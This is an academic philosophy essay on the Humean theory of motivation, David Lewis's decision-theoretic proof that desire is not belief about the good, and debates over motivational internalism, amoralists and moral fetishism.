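John McDowell doubts that we can separate what a virtuous person knows from what she wants. *Virtue and Reason* (McDowell 1979) begins with a kind person, who can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness. She does the kind thing because the situation calls for it, so she must be aware that it does. A lioness defending her cubs is different, because McDowell attributes her courage to instinct. The kind person does not need the concept of kindness and need only think of her action as "the thing to do". McDowell therefore accepts a form of the representation requirement, at least for virtuous action.

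A Humean will object that someone else could see the same situation in the same way and do nothing, so the kind person must also have a desire that the other person lacks. McDowell, following Aristotle, answers that the other person does not see quite the same thing, because a contrary desire has clouded his view. For a brave soldier with good reason to stand firm, the danger is at that moment no reason to leave at all, rather than a reason that is outweighed. McDowell calls this "silencing". A soldier who has to overcome an urge to run may also stay, but Aristotle would credit him with self-control rather than courage, and McDowell infers that this soldier does not fully share the brave soldier's view.

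This answer risks making McDowell's claim true by definition. If the only sign that someone's view is clouded is that he fails to act, then no failure to act could count against the claim. Pigden makes a related criticism of a 1978 paper by McDowell. He says that unless Nagel's argument works, a person could share the virtuous person's view of a situation and see no reason to act, because he lacks her desires. Bakhurst (2022), in *Categorical Moral Requirements*, defends the 1978 paper's view that moral reasons do not depend on an agent's desires.

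*Virtue and Reason* also has an argument that does not depend on Nagel. Suppose you miss a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. Your concern for your friends and your belief that this friend needs comfort explain what you do, and McDowell grants the Humean, for the sake of argument, that the concern is a desire. But other facts about the evening could have engaged your other concerns. You acted on this concern because you saw your friend's trouble as the fact that mattered. Your concern for your friends does not explain why you saw it that way, because someone could act on the same concern while thinking he ought to be elsewhere.

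McDowell thinks the only attitude that could explain it is your whole conception of how to live. He doubts that anyone can reduce that conception to rules or a ranking of concerns. To understand it, we have to see particular situations as you do, or at least grasp how you see them. So a Humean cannot identify the desire first and then add it to a neutral awareness of the facts.

Sinhababu's theory offers a partial answer, because on his account desires also direct attention. A hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the pie and not the grain of the table, and a strong concern for your friend could similarly make you notice her trouble. McDowell can reply that a strong concern may draw attention to the wrong thing. His argument is effective against anyone who expects to identify virtue from a list of desires and their strengths. But it doesn't show that seeing what matters and caring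 about it are a single state. A wine taster may only be able to describe her preferences by pointing to particular wines, yet someone else could detect the same flavours and dislike them.

### What is a desire?

This literature commonly uses "desire" in a broad sense, which PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation* describes as fairly technical, and this creates a problem for the Humean theory. When critics mentioned hopes and wishes, Smith broadened his claim to cover all "pro-attitudes", Davidson's term. But if anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then of course there is a desire behind every action, according to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare. Anna's belief that giving is a duty could then count as a desire, and the Humean theory would exclude nothing.

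The most widely held theory says that a desire is a disposition to act. In its simplest version, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) points out that this would mean a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter. In a better version, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected that a nervous tennis player may believe that serving a certain way will make her double-fault, and this belief may cause her to serve that way even though she does not want to double-fault. Some philosophers therefore say that a desire has the function of bringing about what it is a desire for. The player's belief may cause a double fault, but causing one is not the belief's function. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, observes that accounts like these identify desire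 by what it does together with belief, not by a feeling. The teacher who marks papers without feeling a craving could therefore still have a desire to mark them.

If desires are dispositions, a norm can be built into an agent that doesn't represent it. Dora, who returned the wallet to spare its owner worry, wants him to have it back. That outcome is the content of her desire, and she needs some idea of it to choose her route. But she need not have any state with the content that he ought to have the wallet back. The standard is part of how her desire works, since she keeps trying until he has the wallet and then stops. Her desire cannot be mistaken about what ought to happen, because it has no content about that. Defenders of the representation requirement will again answer that she only conforms to the norm.

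The requirement becomes much more plausible on the "guise of the good" view, which holds that to want something is to represent it as good in at least some way. Davidson came to identify desiring a thing with seeing it as desirable. Dora's desire would then represent the wallet's return as good, and that representation could be correct or incorrect. Every agent moved by a desire would be moved by a representation of something as good. The view also threatens Hume's contrast between reason and passion. If wanting something is the same as believing it good, then the belief that famine relief is good is already a desire.

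Schlosser objects that people often want things that they judge to have nothing good about them. A man who has given up smoking may crave a cigarette while believing that it would only harm him. Stampe and Graham Oddie can allow for this, because they compare desires to perceptions rather than beliefs. The cigarette looks good to the man, just as an oar in water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. But unless there is evidence of this appearance apart from the man's craving, "appearing good" may just be another name for being drawn to something. Stampe replies that nobody can consistently claim to want a thing that does not seem good to them, but a defender of the dispositional view is unlikely to accept that.

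Animals are a further difficulty for the guise of the good. Rats seem to want to get away from cats and to be near other rats, but they do not seem to represent anything as good. A defender could reply that rats have a simpler kind of desire, or that food and company appear good to them in some primitive way. A defender who gives the first reply must explain why human desires would be different. The second reply weakens the idea of representing something as good so much that the view may no longer differ from its rivals. David Lewis also used decision theory to argue against identifying desire with belief about the good.

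### Why the dispute is hard to settle

None of these arguments shows that belief could never motivate without a prior desire. After Little's reply, the direction-of-fit argument no longer rules out such motivation, and Pigden accepts that it is conceptually possible, although he rejects Nagel's argument for it. The best remaining argument for the Humean theory is Sinhababu's, that prior desires explain human actions and feelings more simply than other motives do. Evidence about the mind could weaken this argument. But experience alone is unlikely to settle the question, because people's reports of why they acted are unreliable, and each side has its own explanation of the teacher who feels that duty rather than desire keeps him at home.

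Which evidence is relevant depends on one's theory of desire. Timothy Schroeder, for example, identifies desires with the brain mechanism that drives learning from reward. On his theory, a creature that could not move might have desires. Many who think of desire as a disposition to act would find that absurd, and they could accept a finding about the brain's reward system without accepting that it was a finding about desire.

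Little suggested that the disagreement is about larger questions of agency, normativity and responsibility. Someone who explains actions by the inner states that cause them will look for whatever state led Anna to write the cheque, and will probably call it a desire. McDowell explains a virtuous action by showing how the agent saw the situation. If Anna saw the famine as a reason to give that silenced her reasons to keep the money, McDowell would not think the explanation lacked a separate desire. On the causal approach, Ben may know everything that Anna knows and not care, while on McDowell's, he has not fully understood what she sees.

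## Lewis's proof that desire is not belief about the good

The American philosopher David Lewis opened *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted 1999) with a case in which, according to an imagined opponent, a belief about the good moves you against your desires. Your university department has to choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe it would be good for Meane to get the job. Lewis answered as a Humean that some desires are "warm" and others "cold". You feel enthusiasm at the thought of having Neiss as a colleague and none at the thought of hiring the best candidate, but you desire both.

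The opponent can accept the cold desire but say it is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis tried to prove that no rational person's desires could work like that. The informal case for the Humean theory depends on which explanation of an action seems simplest, but Lewis's argument is mathematical, so we can check exactly what it assumes.

### Desire and belief as numbers

Decision theory represents how confident you are of a proposition A by a probability, P(A), and how much you want A to be true by a value, V(A). Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory, in which V(A) is the average value of the ways A could come true, each weighted by its probability given A. Suppose Meane's appointment would lead either to a brilliant seminar, worth 1, or to a feud, worth 0. If the two are equally likely given the appointment, then V(A) is 0.5.

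The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability that also falls within B, or P(A and B) divided by P(A). On the standard view, if you learn A and nothing else, your new probability for B should be your old probability for B given A.

Lewis wrote A° (read "A halo") for the proposition that it would be good if A were true. The thesis he attacked is that, for every rational agent and every proposition A,

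V(A) = P(A°).

If you are 80% sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, your desire for Meane to get it has strength 0.8. In this simple version, things are either good or not, and values run from 0 to 1. The equation must also keep holding as you learn more, because if your desire simply is your belief, no evidence could separate them.

### The proof

Suppose you learn that Meane has got the job. V(A) was already an average over cases in which Meane gets it, so the news does not change the weights. If the value of each case also stays the same, so does V(A). Your probability for A°, however, becomes what used to be your probability for A° given A. The thesis holds both before and after the news, so

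P(A°) = V(A) = P(A° given A).

This means that A and A° are independent, so learning whether Meane gets the job gives you no evidence about whether it would be good. That is odd if you think hiring committees have any judgement, but the proof does not depend on the oddness, because evidence can make A and A° dependent.

Suppose A and A° are independent and each has a probability of 0.5. A better-informed colleague then tells you that either Meane got the job or it would have been good if Meane had. You rule out the case in which neither is true and divide its probability equally among the other three cases.

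| | Before the news | After learning "A or A°" |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job, and that is good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Meane gets the job, and that is not good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Meane does not get the job, but it would be good | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 |
| P(A°) | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| P(A° given A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| V(A) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

You are now more confident that it would be good for Meane to get the job, but you do not want it any more than before. The news ruled out no case in which Meane gets the job, so it could not affect an average over those cases. The gap can be much larger. If A and A° each start with a probability of 0.01, the same news raises P(A°) to just over 0.5 and leaves V(A) at 0.01. Replacing "equals" in the thesis with "roughly equals" or "is proportional to" therefore does not help, as Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief*.

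Lewis gave this short proof in *Desire as belief II* (1996). His 1988 proof was harder because it used evidence that makes a proposition more or less likely without making it certain. *General Dynamic Triviality Theorems* (Russell and Hawthorne 2015) gives another version, which shows how restrictive the thesis is. If A and A° both have nonzero probability, the two sides of the equation can stay equal only if the probability that neither A nor A° is true was initially zero. You would then have to be certain that if A is not good, A is true.

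Perhaps nobody ever learns only "A or A°", since you would also learn that your colleague chose to tell you this, and might guess why. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, thinks this is the natural place to resist the proof, because we may be unable to get purely factual information without changing any of our views about what is good. But any evidence that raised P(A°) without affecting P(A° given A) would cause the same problem for the thesis, so a defender would have to explain why no such evidence is possible.

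### Making the belief conditional

In the table, P(A° given A) matches V(A) both before and after the news. Huw Price proposed this as the correct equation in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989):

V(A) = P(A° given A).

You want Meane to get the job to the degree that you think it is good, supposing that Meane gets it. Lewis's proof does not apply to this version, because both sides of the equation are already conditional on A (here, that Meane gets the job).

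Lewis replied that Price's equation makes all your desires derive from a desire for a single proposition. A complete possible world settles every question, including what is good, so the probability that it is good, given that world, must be 1 or 0. By Price's equation, that probability is the world's value. Let G be the proposition that one of the worlds with value 1 is actual. Since V(A) is an average over worlds, it equals P(G given A), so all your desires derive from wanting G. Lewis granted that this was a kind of anti-Humeanism but thought it was the wrong kind.

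In Campbell's (2017) reconstruction of the complaint in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, G is an objective good that is the same for everyone, so rational people with the same starting probabilities and the same evidence would have to want the same things. Lewis was looking for a form of anti-Humeanism that lets them differ. The complaint is a weak reply to Price. If A° is the same proposition for everyone, as Hájek and Pettit read Lewis, then the original thesis has the same consequence. If A° can differ from person to person, as Campbell thinks, then so can G. And a philosopher who believes that reason settles what is good would welcome the conclusion that rational people with the same evidence and starting probabilities must want the same things.

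Price gives up the idea that a desire is a degree of belief in some proposition. In 1976 Lewis argued that no fixed proposition has a probability that stays equal to a given conditional probability however the agent's opinions change. Etlin (2008), in *Desire, belief, and conditional belief*, writes that desires can apparently be "at best conditional beliefs about goodness" as a result.

The 1976 argument also bears on Campbell's objection. Campbell argues that if the original thesis is true, P(A°) must equal the probability that something good happens given A. On that reading, A° is not an ordinary proposition that can overlap with A as it does in the table, and Campbell concludes that Lewis begged the question. But Lewis was surely entitled to treat A° as an ordinary proposition, since his opponents held that to desire something is to believe such a proposition. If the 1976 argument is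 sound, no proposition can meet Campbell's requirement on A°, and the thesis fails anyway. Campbell anticipates this answer and replies that the 1976 argument is controversial.

### Letting "good" change its meaning

Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but notice that it keeps A° fixed while your probabilities change. The word "I" refers to a different person depending on who uses it. Perhaps "good" is similar, and what you believe when you believe something is good depends on your state of mind. After your colleague's news, the old A° has a probability of 0.667, but "it would be good for Meane to get the job" may now express a different proposition, with a probability of 0.5.

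Lewis anticipated this reply and thought that "no anti-Humean should celebrate such an easy victory". If we may pick a new proposition after each change of mind, we can nearly always find one whose probability equals V(A). For example, when V(A) is 0.5, we could pick the proposition that a fair coin will land heads.

Hájek and Pettit answer that an easy victory is still a victory, and that some established moral theories choose the proposition in a principled way. According to what G. E. Moore called subjectivism, someone who calls Meane's appointment good expresses the belief that they approve of it. The familiar difficulty is that if you call it good and I call it bad, we each correctly report an attitude and do not disagree about any fact. Hájek and Pettit suggest that we may still have something to argue about if we both assume that our minds work alike, because the difference is then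 a sign that one of us has gone wrong.

Subjectivism keeps desire and belief together, but it seems to make the belief depend on the desire. If I believe that I approve of the appointment, a Humean will say that I want Meane hired and have noticed that I do.

Their other example is more promising. Many consequentialists hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good by the agent's own expectations. Goodness is then the same for everyone, and only the expectations vary. However, if someone knew her own expectations, her degree of belief that an act was right would always be 1 or 0, although she might want some acts only moderately. Russell and Hawthorne raise the opposite difficulty for proposals of this kind in general, which is that we are not always in a position to know our own states of mind. If she is unsure what she expects, it is not obvious why that uncertainty should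 match the strength of her desire.

### Does learning A leave its value unchanged?

The first step of the proof assumed that V(A) stays the same when you learn A. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance and reject it in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016), as Stefánsson had already done in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* (2014). They interpret V(A) as how welcome the news of A would be. If you are almost certain that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is hardly news, though hearing that you won't would be devastating. Economists who measure a desire by what someone would give up to satisfy it should agree, because nobody would give up anything to bring about something that is already true.

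The formal reason is that Jeffrey gave tautologies, such as "either it will rain or it won't", a constant value, usually zero, since they are never news. Once you are certain of A, learning A is no more informative than learning a tautology, so V(A) moves to the same neutral value.

Lewis argued for Invariance on the grounds that a fully specific case includes the facts about what is good in it, so your opinions about goodness cannot affect its value. If pain were the only good thing and we were all about to suffer it for ever, that would be good. Lewis said he valued this case highly, though he thought it had almost no chance of being true. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a case would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain would be good without accepting that there is a further fact about whether it would be good for rain to be good.

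Their objection does not rescue the original thesis, though. Suppose the neutral value is c. When you learn that you have won a lottery, the value of winning falls to c, so the thesis requires you to assign probability c to the claim that it is good that you won. When you learn that your house has burned down, the value of the fire rises to c, so you must assign the same probability to the claim that it is good that the house burned down. No sensible person would assign both claims the same probability unless "good" had changed its meaning in the way Hájek and Pettit describe. Bradley and Stefánsson defend a version of the thesis that includes such a shift.

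Russell and Hawthorne measure value differently. For them, the value of a tautology is how good you expect the world to be, so it drops when you hear about the fire, while the value of the fire does not change. Invariance then holds, and Lewis's proof works. With a fixed A°, the thesis fails on either measure.

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, argue that an anti-Humean can avoid Invariance, and so escape Lewis's argument, by using causal decision theory. On this theory, an act's value depends on what it would bring about, not on what it is evidence for. Taking medicine, for example, may be evidence that you are ill, but it would still make you better. Williams replies that on popular formulations of causal decision theory, one can rebuild the proof for agents who know the relevant objective chances. One formulation does block the proof, but he thinks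 it is objectionable on other grounds.

### How likely to be good, and how good

Bradley and Stefánsson have a simpler counterexample that uses neither Invariance nor learning. You are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob when both fall overboard. You are almost certain, with a probability of 0.95, that saving Ann would be good. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving Ann alone, so the thesis would require a probability of 1.9 that saving both is good, and no probability exceeds 1. By the same reasoning, with six friends in the water, your probability that saving any particular one would be good could be no higher than 1/6.

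The thesis's most basic mistake seems to be confusing how likely something is to be good with how good it is. Russell and Hawthorne imagine a box that very probably contains a pair of socks but might contain a deadly python. If you put the chance of socks at 0.9, and value the socks at 1 and the python at −100, then opening the box is very likely to be good. But its expected value is 0.9 − 10 = −9.1, so you should leave it shut.

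Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, had already proposed that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. If Gᵢ is the proposition that the world is good to degree i, then

V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × P(Gᵢ given A).

Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this. They will still disagree about what makes a world good, since a Humean thinks it ultimately depends on what people desire. Bradley and Stefánsson show that the equation follows from Jeffrey's formula once we sort worlds by how good they are. Because they reject Invariance, however, they have to let the contents of the Gᵢ change as the agent learns. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis*, proves that Broome's thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases, so accepting the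 thesis in any other case also means rejecting at least one of those conditions.

### What the theorem leaves to the anti-Humean

Lewis's theorem shows that the strength of a rational desire cannot always equal the probability of a fixed proposition about goodness if agents learn by the standard rule, can learn propositions such as "A or A°", and value each fully specific case the same before and after learning. The two numbers can be equal at a particular moment, but they cannot be guaranteed to stay equal after the next piece of evidence, as they would have to if they measured a single state.

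Russell and Hawthorne show that looser principles also run into trouble. One plausible principle is that if you learn that A is better than B, you should want A more than B. They prove that on this principle a million dollars could not be better than a pleasant lunch if you were going to get both. But their proof depends on someone who already knows that she will get both, so neither is news to her and V is the same for both. This looks more like a limit of V as a measure of desire than a discovery about value, and restricting the principle to things the agent is still unsure of would block the proof.

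The theorem does not affect Nagel's view that beliefs produce desires. Your belief that hiring Meane would be good could cause you to want it even if the strength of your desire did not equal your confidence. A rational link between belief and desire would not refute the Humean theory either. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that Michael Smith, a Humean, allows that rationality may require certain desires to accompany certain beliefs.

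Desires may even be beliefs, if one drops Lewis's equation. Gregory, in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, argues that to want to do something is to believe that you have a reason to do it. He sets Lewis's objection aside, but reasons, like desires, vary in strength. He could therefore match the strength of a desire to how strong you think the reason is, rather than to how sure you are that it exists. Gregory also separates wanting from being motivated. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but does not always do so. On his view, a smoker who believes she has good reason to quit wants to quit, even if she cannot get herself to try.

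## Whether judging an act right already motivates

On Gregory's account, the smoker wants to quit even if she never feels moved to try. It is harder to imagine someone who judges that she morally ought to do something but has no inclination to do it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith imagines waiting for a charity collector to knock while a friend persuades him that he ought to give. We expect him to give when the knock comes. If he doesn't, we look for a special explanation, perhaps that he has changed his mind or that his will is weak. Faraci and McPherson (2017) point out in *Ethical Judgment and Motivation* that it would not be puzzling if he kept his money when he believed only that a gift would help the charity, or that etiquette called for one.

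Internalists explain the expectation by a necessary connection. In the version that Björklund and colleagues call simple internalism:

Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it.

The evidence for this claim is indirect because, as Faraci and McPherson point out, our expectations reveal what we tacitly believe about moral judgements, and those beliefs could be wrong.

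### The argument to non-cognitivism

Much of the interest in internalism comes from its use, together with the Humean theory, against cognitivism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Russ Shafer-Landau's statement of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Necessarily, anyone who sincerely judges an act right is motivated to some extent to do it.
2. Beliefs by themselves neither motivate nor produce any state that does.
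3. Therefore, moral judgements are not beliefs.

The second premise is a strict form of the Humean theory, because it also rules out beliefs that produce desires. Philosophers who think that moral judgements are beliefs have to reject some part of the argument. Peter Railton and David Brink reject the first premise, and McDowell rejects the second. Shafer-Landau rejects both, because he thinks moral beliefs can motivate by themselves but that exhaustion or depression can stop them from doing so. Smith accepts refined versions of both premises but denies that the conclusion follows.

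The argument's first premise says that motivation always accompanies the judgement, but something other than the judgement might supply it. Suppose that everyone capable of moral judgement necessarily desired to do what they ought. The judgement could then be a belief that does not itself motivate, and the motivation would still always be there. Faraci and McPherson ask why we should think that every possible judge has such a desire. Non-cognitivists don't need this assumption, because on their view the judgement is itself a desire-like state. The argument is therefore best taken as an inference to the simplest explanation, and its strength depends on how closely judgement and motivation are connected.

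### Depression and the conditional versions

Alfred Mele described a woman whose husband and children have died in a plane crash. For years she has helped an ailing uncle because she believes she is required to. *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution* (Suikkanen, 2023) quotes Mele's suggestion that she may keep this belief while clinical depression leaves her "utterly unmotivated to assist him". Michael Stocker had made a similar point about depression in 1979. Simple internalism is the view that judging an act right necessarily motivates the person who judges it, so a single possible case of this kind would refute it.

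An internalist can reply that the woman still has some motivation, too faint for her to notice, and Mele's description doesn't rule this out. But the same reply would protect simple internalism from any counterexample, and the only evidence for this unnoticed motivation is the theory itself. Michael Cholbi offers better support by arguing that real depression doesn't remove moral motivation as completely as the example assumes. If he is right, the woman is less realistic but still possible.

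Most internalists now add a condition:

Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, and she is in condition C, she is at least somewhat motivated to do it.

On one proposal, C is being psychologically normal, where "normal" refers to how a mind is supposed to work, not to what is common. This suits non-cognitivists who think of moral judgements as dispositions that depression can block. They can keep their theory, but they lose the easy argument for it, which was that moral judgements guarantee motivation and beliefs cannot. If the judgement can exist without motivation, it does not guarantee motivation either. A cognitivist can say that the woman has the same belief as before and that her illness has broken the mechanism that used to turn it into a desire.

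Smith's condition is practical rationality. He holds that to judge an act right is to believe that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. If the woman believes that a fully rational version of herself would want her to help her uncle, but she has no desire to help him, her attitudes are incoherent. Rational people tend to remove such conflicts, in this case by acquiring the desire. A belief can therefore explain the connection if we read the second premise as allowing a belief and a general tendency towards coherence to produce a desire.

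Smith's version of internalism does not seem to favour either cognitivism or non-cognitivism. It might support cognitivism if only a belief with the right content could explain why it is irrational to be unmoved by one's judgment. But Suikkanen describes a non-cognitivist counterpart, on which to judge that one ought to help is perhaps to plan to have a desire to help. Someone who has that plan but lacks the desire is also incoherent.

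The remaining condition Björklund and colleagues discuss is moral perceptiveness. On McDowell's view, a virtuous person sees what a situation calls for, and anyone who sees it as clearly will want to act. If seeing the situation this way is enough to move a person without a separate desire, the Humean theory is false. An argument therefore cannot use both this kind of internalism and the Humean theory as premises.

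Adding a condition to internalism, such as practical rationality, risks making it trivial. If "practically rational" just means "motivated to do what one judges right", internalism is only the claim that moral judgements motivate the people they motivate. Adina Roskies raises this objection against Smith. Faraci and McPherson avoid it by defining rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes. We can recognise incoherence in other cases, such as when someone believes both that it is raining and that it isn't. But this works only if being unmoved by one's own moral judgement is a similar kind of incoherence.

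Lillehammer (1997), in *Smith on Moral Fetishism*, finds it awkward that Smith's principle implies people are irrational if their moral judgements don't move them, however poor those judgements are. Suppose a man believes, because his family taught him so, that he ought to shun his sister for marrying outside their faith, but he has no inclination to do it. Smith would have to call him irrational. Perhaps that is acceptable if it means only that his attitudes conflict, since the best way to resolve the conflict may be to change his judgement.

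### The amoralist

Depression saps motivation of every kind, whereas amoralists may have plenty of energy and strong desires but do not care about morality. Faraci and McPherson's example is Thrasymachus in Plato's *Republic*, who believes, roughly, that justice is whatever serves the powerful, and is unmoved by its demands. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir's paper *Moral Cognitivism and Motivation* (1999) uses the example of a man called Patrick. Wallace (2001) describes him in a commentary on that paper as apparently adept at moral thinking but with no tendency to care whether he complies with the moral conclusions he accepts.

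R. M. Hare suggested that apparent amoralists use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A visitor might write that "justice" in a certain town involves many public beatings, without judging the beatings just. An unrepentant criminal who hopes for a shorter sentence may tell the court that what he did was "wrong". Thrasymachus may only be saying what other people call just. Hare's account is surely true of some apparent amoralists, but it would not fit Patrick if he argued that his neighbours were mistaken about what is right, because he could hardly be reporting their opinion.

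Another internalist reply is that amoralists have not mastered moral concepts. Faraci and McPherson imagine a man who grows up without any ethical concepts and then joins a society that has them. He learns how people use "ought" and can follow their conversations, but he never feels any inclination to do what he says he ought to do. He may have learned to use the word without making the judgement, or he may understand the word perfectly well and not care. Which description is right depends on whether motivation is part of mastering the concept, and that is what the two sides disagree about.

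Svavarsdóttir proposes that we treat Patrick's behaviour as something to explain. One possible explanation is that he makes moral judgements and is indifferent to them. Internalists rule this out in advance, so they need to give a reason, and she thinks any reason they could give would already assume internalism. Her argument is effective against someone who treats internalism as obvious, but it does not show that such indifference is possible, since an explanation can seem available and still be incoherent.

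Wallace agrees with her about simple internalism, but he thinks the description of Patrick fits two people. One believes he is obliged to help victims of persecution and that this counts strongly in favour of helping them, yet he doesn't care whether he helps. He is irrational by his own standards. The other accepts the obligation but denies that it gives him any reason to act. His indifference fits his other opinions, so it is harder to call him incoherent. Smith's internalism excludes this second Patrick only because Smith thinks that to judge an act right is to believe that one has a reason to do it.

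The example is therefore more convincing the more sharply we distinguish morality from reasons. We can easily imagine someone who is unmoved by what he *morally* ought to do because he thinks that, all things considered, he ought to do something else. A person who is unmoved by what she thinks she ought to do all things considered is stranger. Faraci and McPherson suggest that she might see doing it as running "roughshod over everything she most cares about". If Patrick is possible but she is not, then it is a mistake to think that moral judgements are always judgements about what we have reason to do. A version of internalism about "ought" in the wider sense would survive.

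Victor, who returns the wallet for the reward, raises a different problem. Without the reward, he is an amoralist about lost property. With it, he judges that returning the wallet is right and is motivated to return it, so he satisfies the formula for simple internalism, although his judgement has nothing to do with his motivation. Andrew Sneddon uses such cases against internalism, arguing that people like Victor make genuine moral judgements and need not be irrational. An internalist who means that the judgement itself brings the motivation needs a stronger formula, and must then explain why Victor is not a counterexample even when the reward is on offer.

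Psychopaths and patients with certain brain injuries may be real amoralists, but how to interpret the evidence about them is in dispute.

### Past motivation and other people's

Some cases seem to escape the conditional versions too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who judges that she ought to work for the sick and the poor, and who does so for twenty years. She then decides that she has done enough and loses all motivation to continue, though she still judges that she ought to. She need not be depressed, and she speaks sincerely. Now compare someone who says that a life of service is good but has never cared about anybody except herself. Many people find it more natural to credit the retired aid worker with a moral judgement than the lifelong egoist. Differences of this sort have led some internalists to defer the connection:

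Necessarily, if a person judges that she morally ought to do something, either she is at least somewhat motivated to do it, or motivation accompanies some relevantly connected moral judgements.

The connected judgements may be the person's own past judgements, as with the aid worker, or those of her community. To support the communal version, Faraci and McPherson describe a planet, Anethicalia, whose inhabitants speak a language that sounds just like English. They often say that they "ought" to save the dying and look after their children, but these judgements do not motivate them at all. Some philosophers conclude that their "ought" does not mean what ours does, although one unmoved speaker in an otherwise ordinary community could still use the word in our sense.

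Faraci and McPherson also explain why we should be wary of this reaction. On a plausible view, ethics is about things like prudence, cooperation and special relationships. People develop words for such things because they care about them, so we have to imagine a society that has developed the vocabulary without caring. Our intuitions about such a strange case may not be reliable.

Deferring the connection also greatly weakens the argument for non-cognitivism. Non-cognitivism is a theory about the state an individual is in when she makes a moral judgement. If motivation in her neighbours is enough for the connection to hold, her own state need not motivate anyone. Two people could even have identical brains and dispositions while only one of them made ethical judgements, because only one lived in the right community. James Dreier has shown how a cognitivist could explain such a connection,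 by supposing that "good" refers to whatever property the speaker likes actions to have. The judgement that an act is good is then a belief that it has that property, and her likes determine which property that is. To allow for amoralists, Dreier lets the property be determined instead by the speaker's former likes, or by those of other people suitably connected to her.

### Planets and Tuesday beliefs

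Jon Tresan proposed in 2006 a version of internalism that does not constrain the nature of moral judgement at all:

Necessarily, a mental state counts as a moral judgement only if motivation accompanies it.

Tresan's view resembles simple internalism but explains the necessary link between moral judgement and motivation differently. Björklund and colleagues illustrate it with his comparison to planets. Every planet necessarily orbits a star, but only because we would not call the same lump of rock a planet if it drifted through empty space. Nothing special in its nature forces it into orbit. Similarly, a moral judgement could be an ordinary belief that does not itself motivate, and that we call a moral judgement only when motivation happens to accompany it. Faraci and McPherson illustrate Tresan's point with the "Tuesday belief", meaning any belief that someone holds on a Tuesday. By definition,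 Tuesday beliefs never occur on Wednesdays, so explaining this requires no psychological theory.

The argument to non-cognitivism confuses two claims. The first is that nothing could be a moral judgement without motivation. The second is that the state that is in fact a moral judgement could not have existed without motivation. The argument needs the second claim, but the intuitions about amoralists support only the first. If we are reluctant to say that Patrick has moral opinions, the way we use the term "moral opinion" may be enough to explain why. Tresan prefers a communal version of the first claim, in which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. Elizabeth Radcliffe reads Hume in a similar way, as holding that a feeling of moral disapproval must come before the belief.

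In an article printed alongside Smith (2024), *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Strandberg doubts that Tresan's idea can be combined with Smith's internalism. Calling a state a "moral judgement" only when motivation accompanies it may just be a way of classifying states. But Smith claims that the judgement guarantees motivation *in rational people*, and it is hard to see why rationality would make that difference unless the judgement had a particular content. So Tresan's proposal blocks the inference from simple internalism, but conditional internalists like Smith still need an account of what moral judgements are about.

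### Wanting to do what is right

Smith's main argument for internalism starts from what happens when people change their minds. Suppose you have always voted for the libertarian party. A friend convinces you that you ought to vote for the social democrats, and you become motivated to do so. Smith thinks that motivation reliably follows judgement in this way in good and strong-willed people, and that externalists cannot acceptably explain why.

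His argument depends on two ways of understanding "she wants to do what is right", which Lillehammer explains with Quine's sentence "I want a sloop". On the de dicto reading, I want to own some sloop or other, and I presumably need the concept of a sloop to want that. On the de re reading, I want a certain boat that is in fact a sloop, whether or not I know what a sloop is. Similarly, someone can want to do whatever is right, under that description, or want to do a particular thing that is in fact right. Dora's desire to spare the owner worry is a de re desire to do what is right, although she never considers whether it is right. A de dicto desire satisfies the representation requirement because rightness is part of what the agent wants, but an agent can have a de re desire without representing the norm at all.

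*Moral Fetishism and a Third Desire for What's Right* argues that this debate has overlooked another reading of the desire to do what's right, one that the linguist Janet Fodor identified. I might want a boat with one mast and one headsail without having a particular boat in mind or knowing that such boats are sloops. Similarly, a person could want to help somebody or other, when helping is right, without thinking of helping as right.

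Suppose you wanted to vote for the libertarians, but now believe that voting for the social democrats is right and want to vote for them instead. Smith argues that the externalist cannot explain this change by your old desire, and so must appeal to a de dicto desire to do whatever is right. You would then want to vote for the social democrats only as a means to doing what is right. Smith objects that good people care directly about honesty, justice and the welfare of their families and friends. If a man saves his wife rather than a stranger only because he wants to do what is right and believes that this is right, he has, in Bernard Williams's phrase, "one thought too many". Smith calls this kind of motivation a fetish. On his own view, judging an act right gives a rational person a direct desire to do it.

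Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argues that Smith fails to establish his practicality requirement, the claim that anyone who judges an act right but is unmoved by that judgement is practically irrational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp replies to the fetishism charge that a good person can want to do what is right and also care directly about her family. He adds that an externalist need not appeal to a desire to do what is right. People might instead be disposed to desire, immediately and for itself, whatever they come to believe is right. This disposition would explain the change of vote, and you would want the social democrats to win for its own sake.

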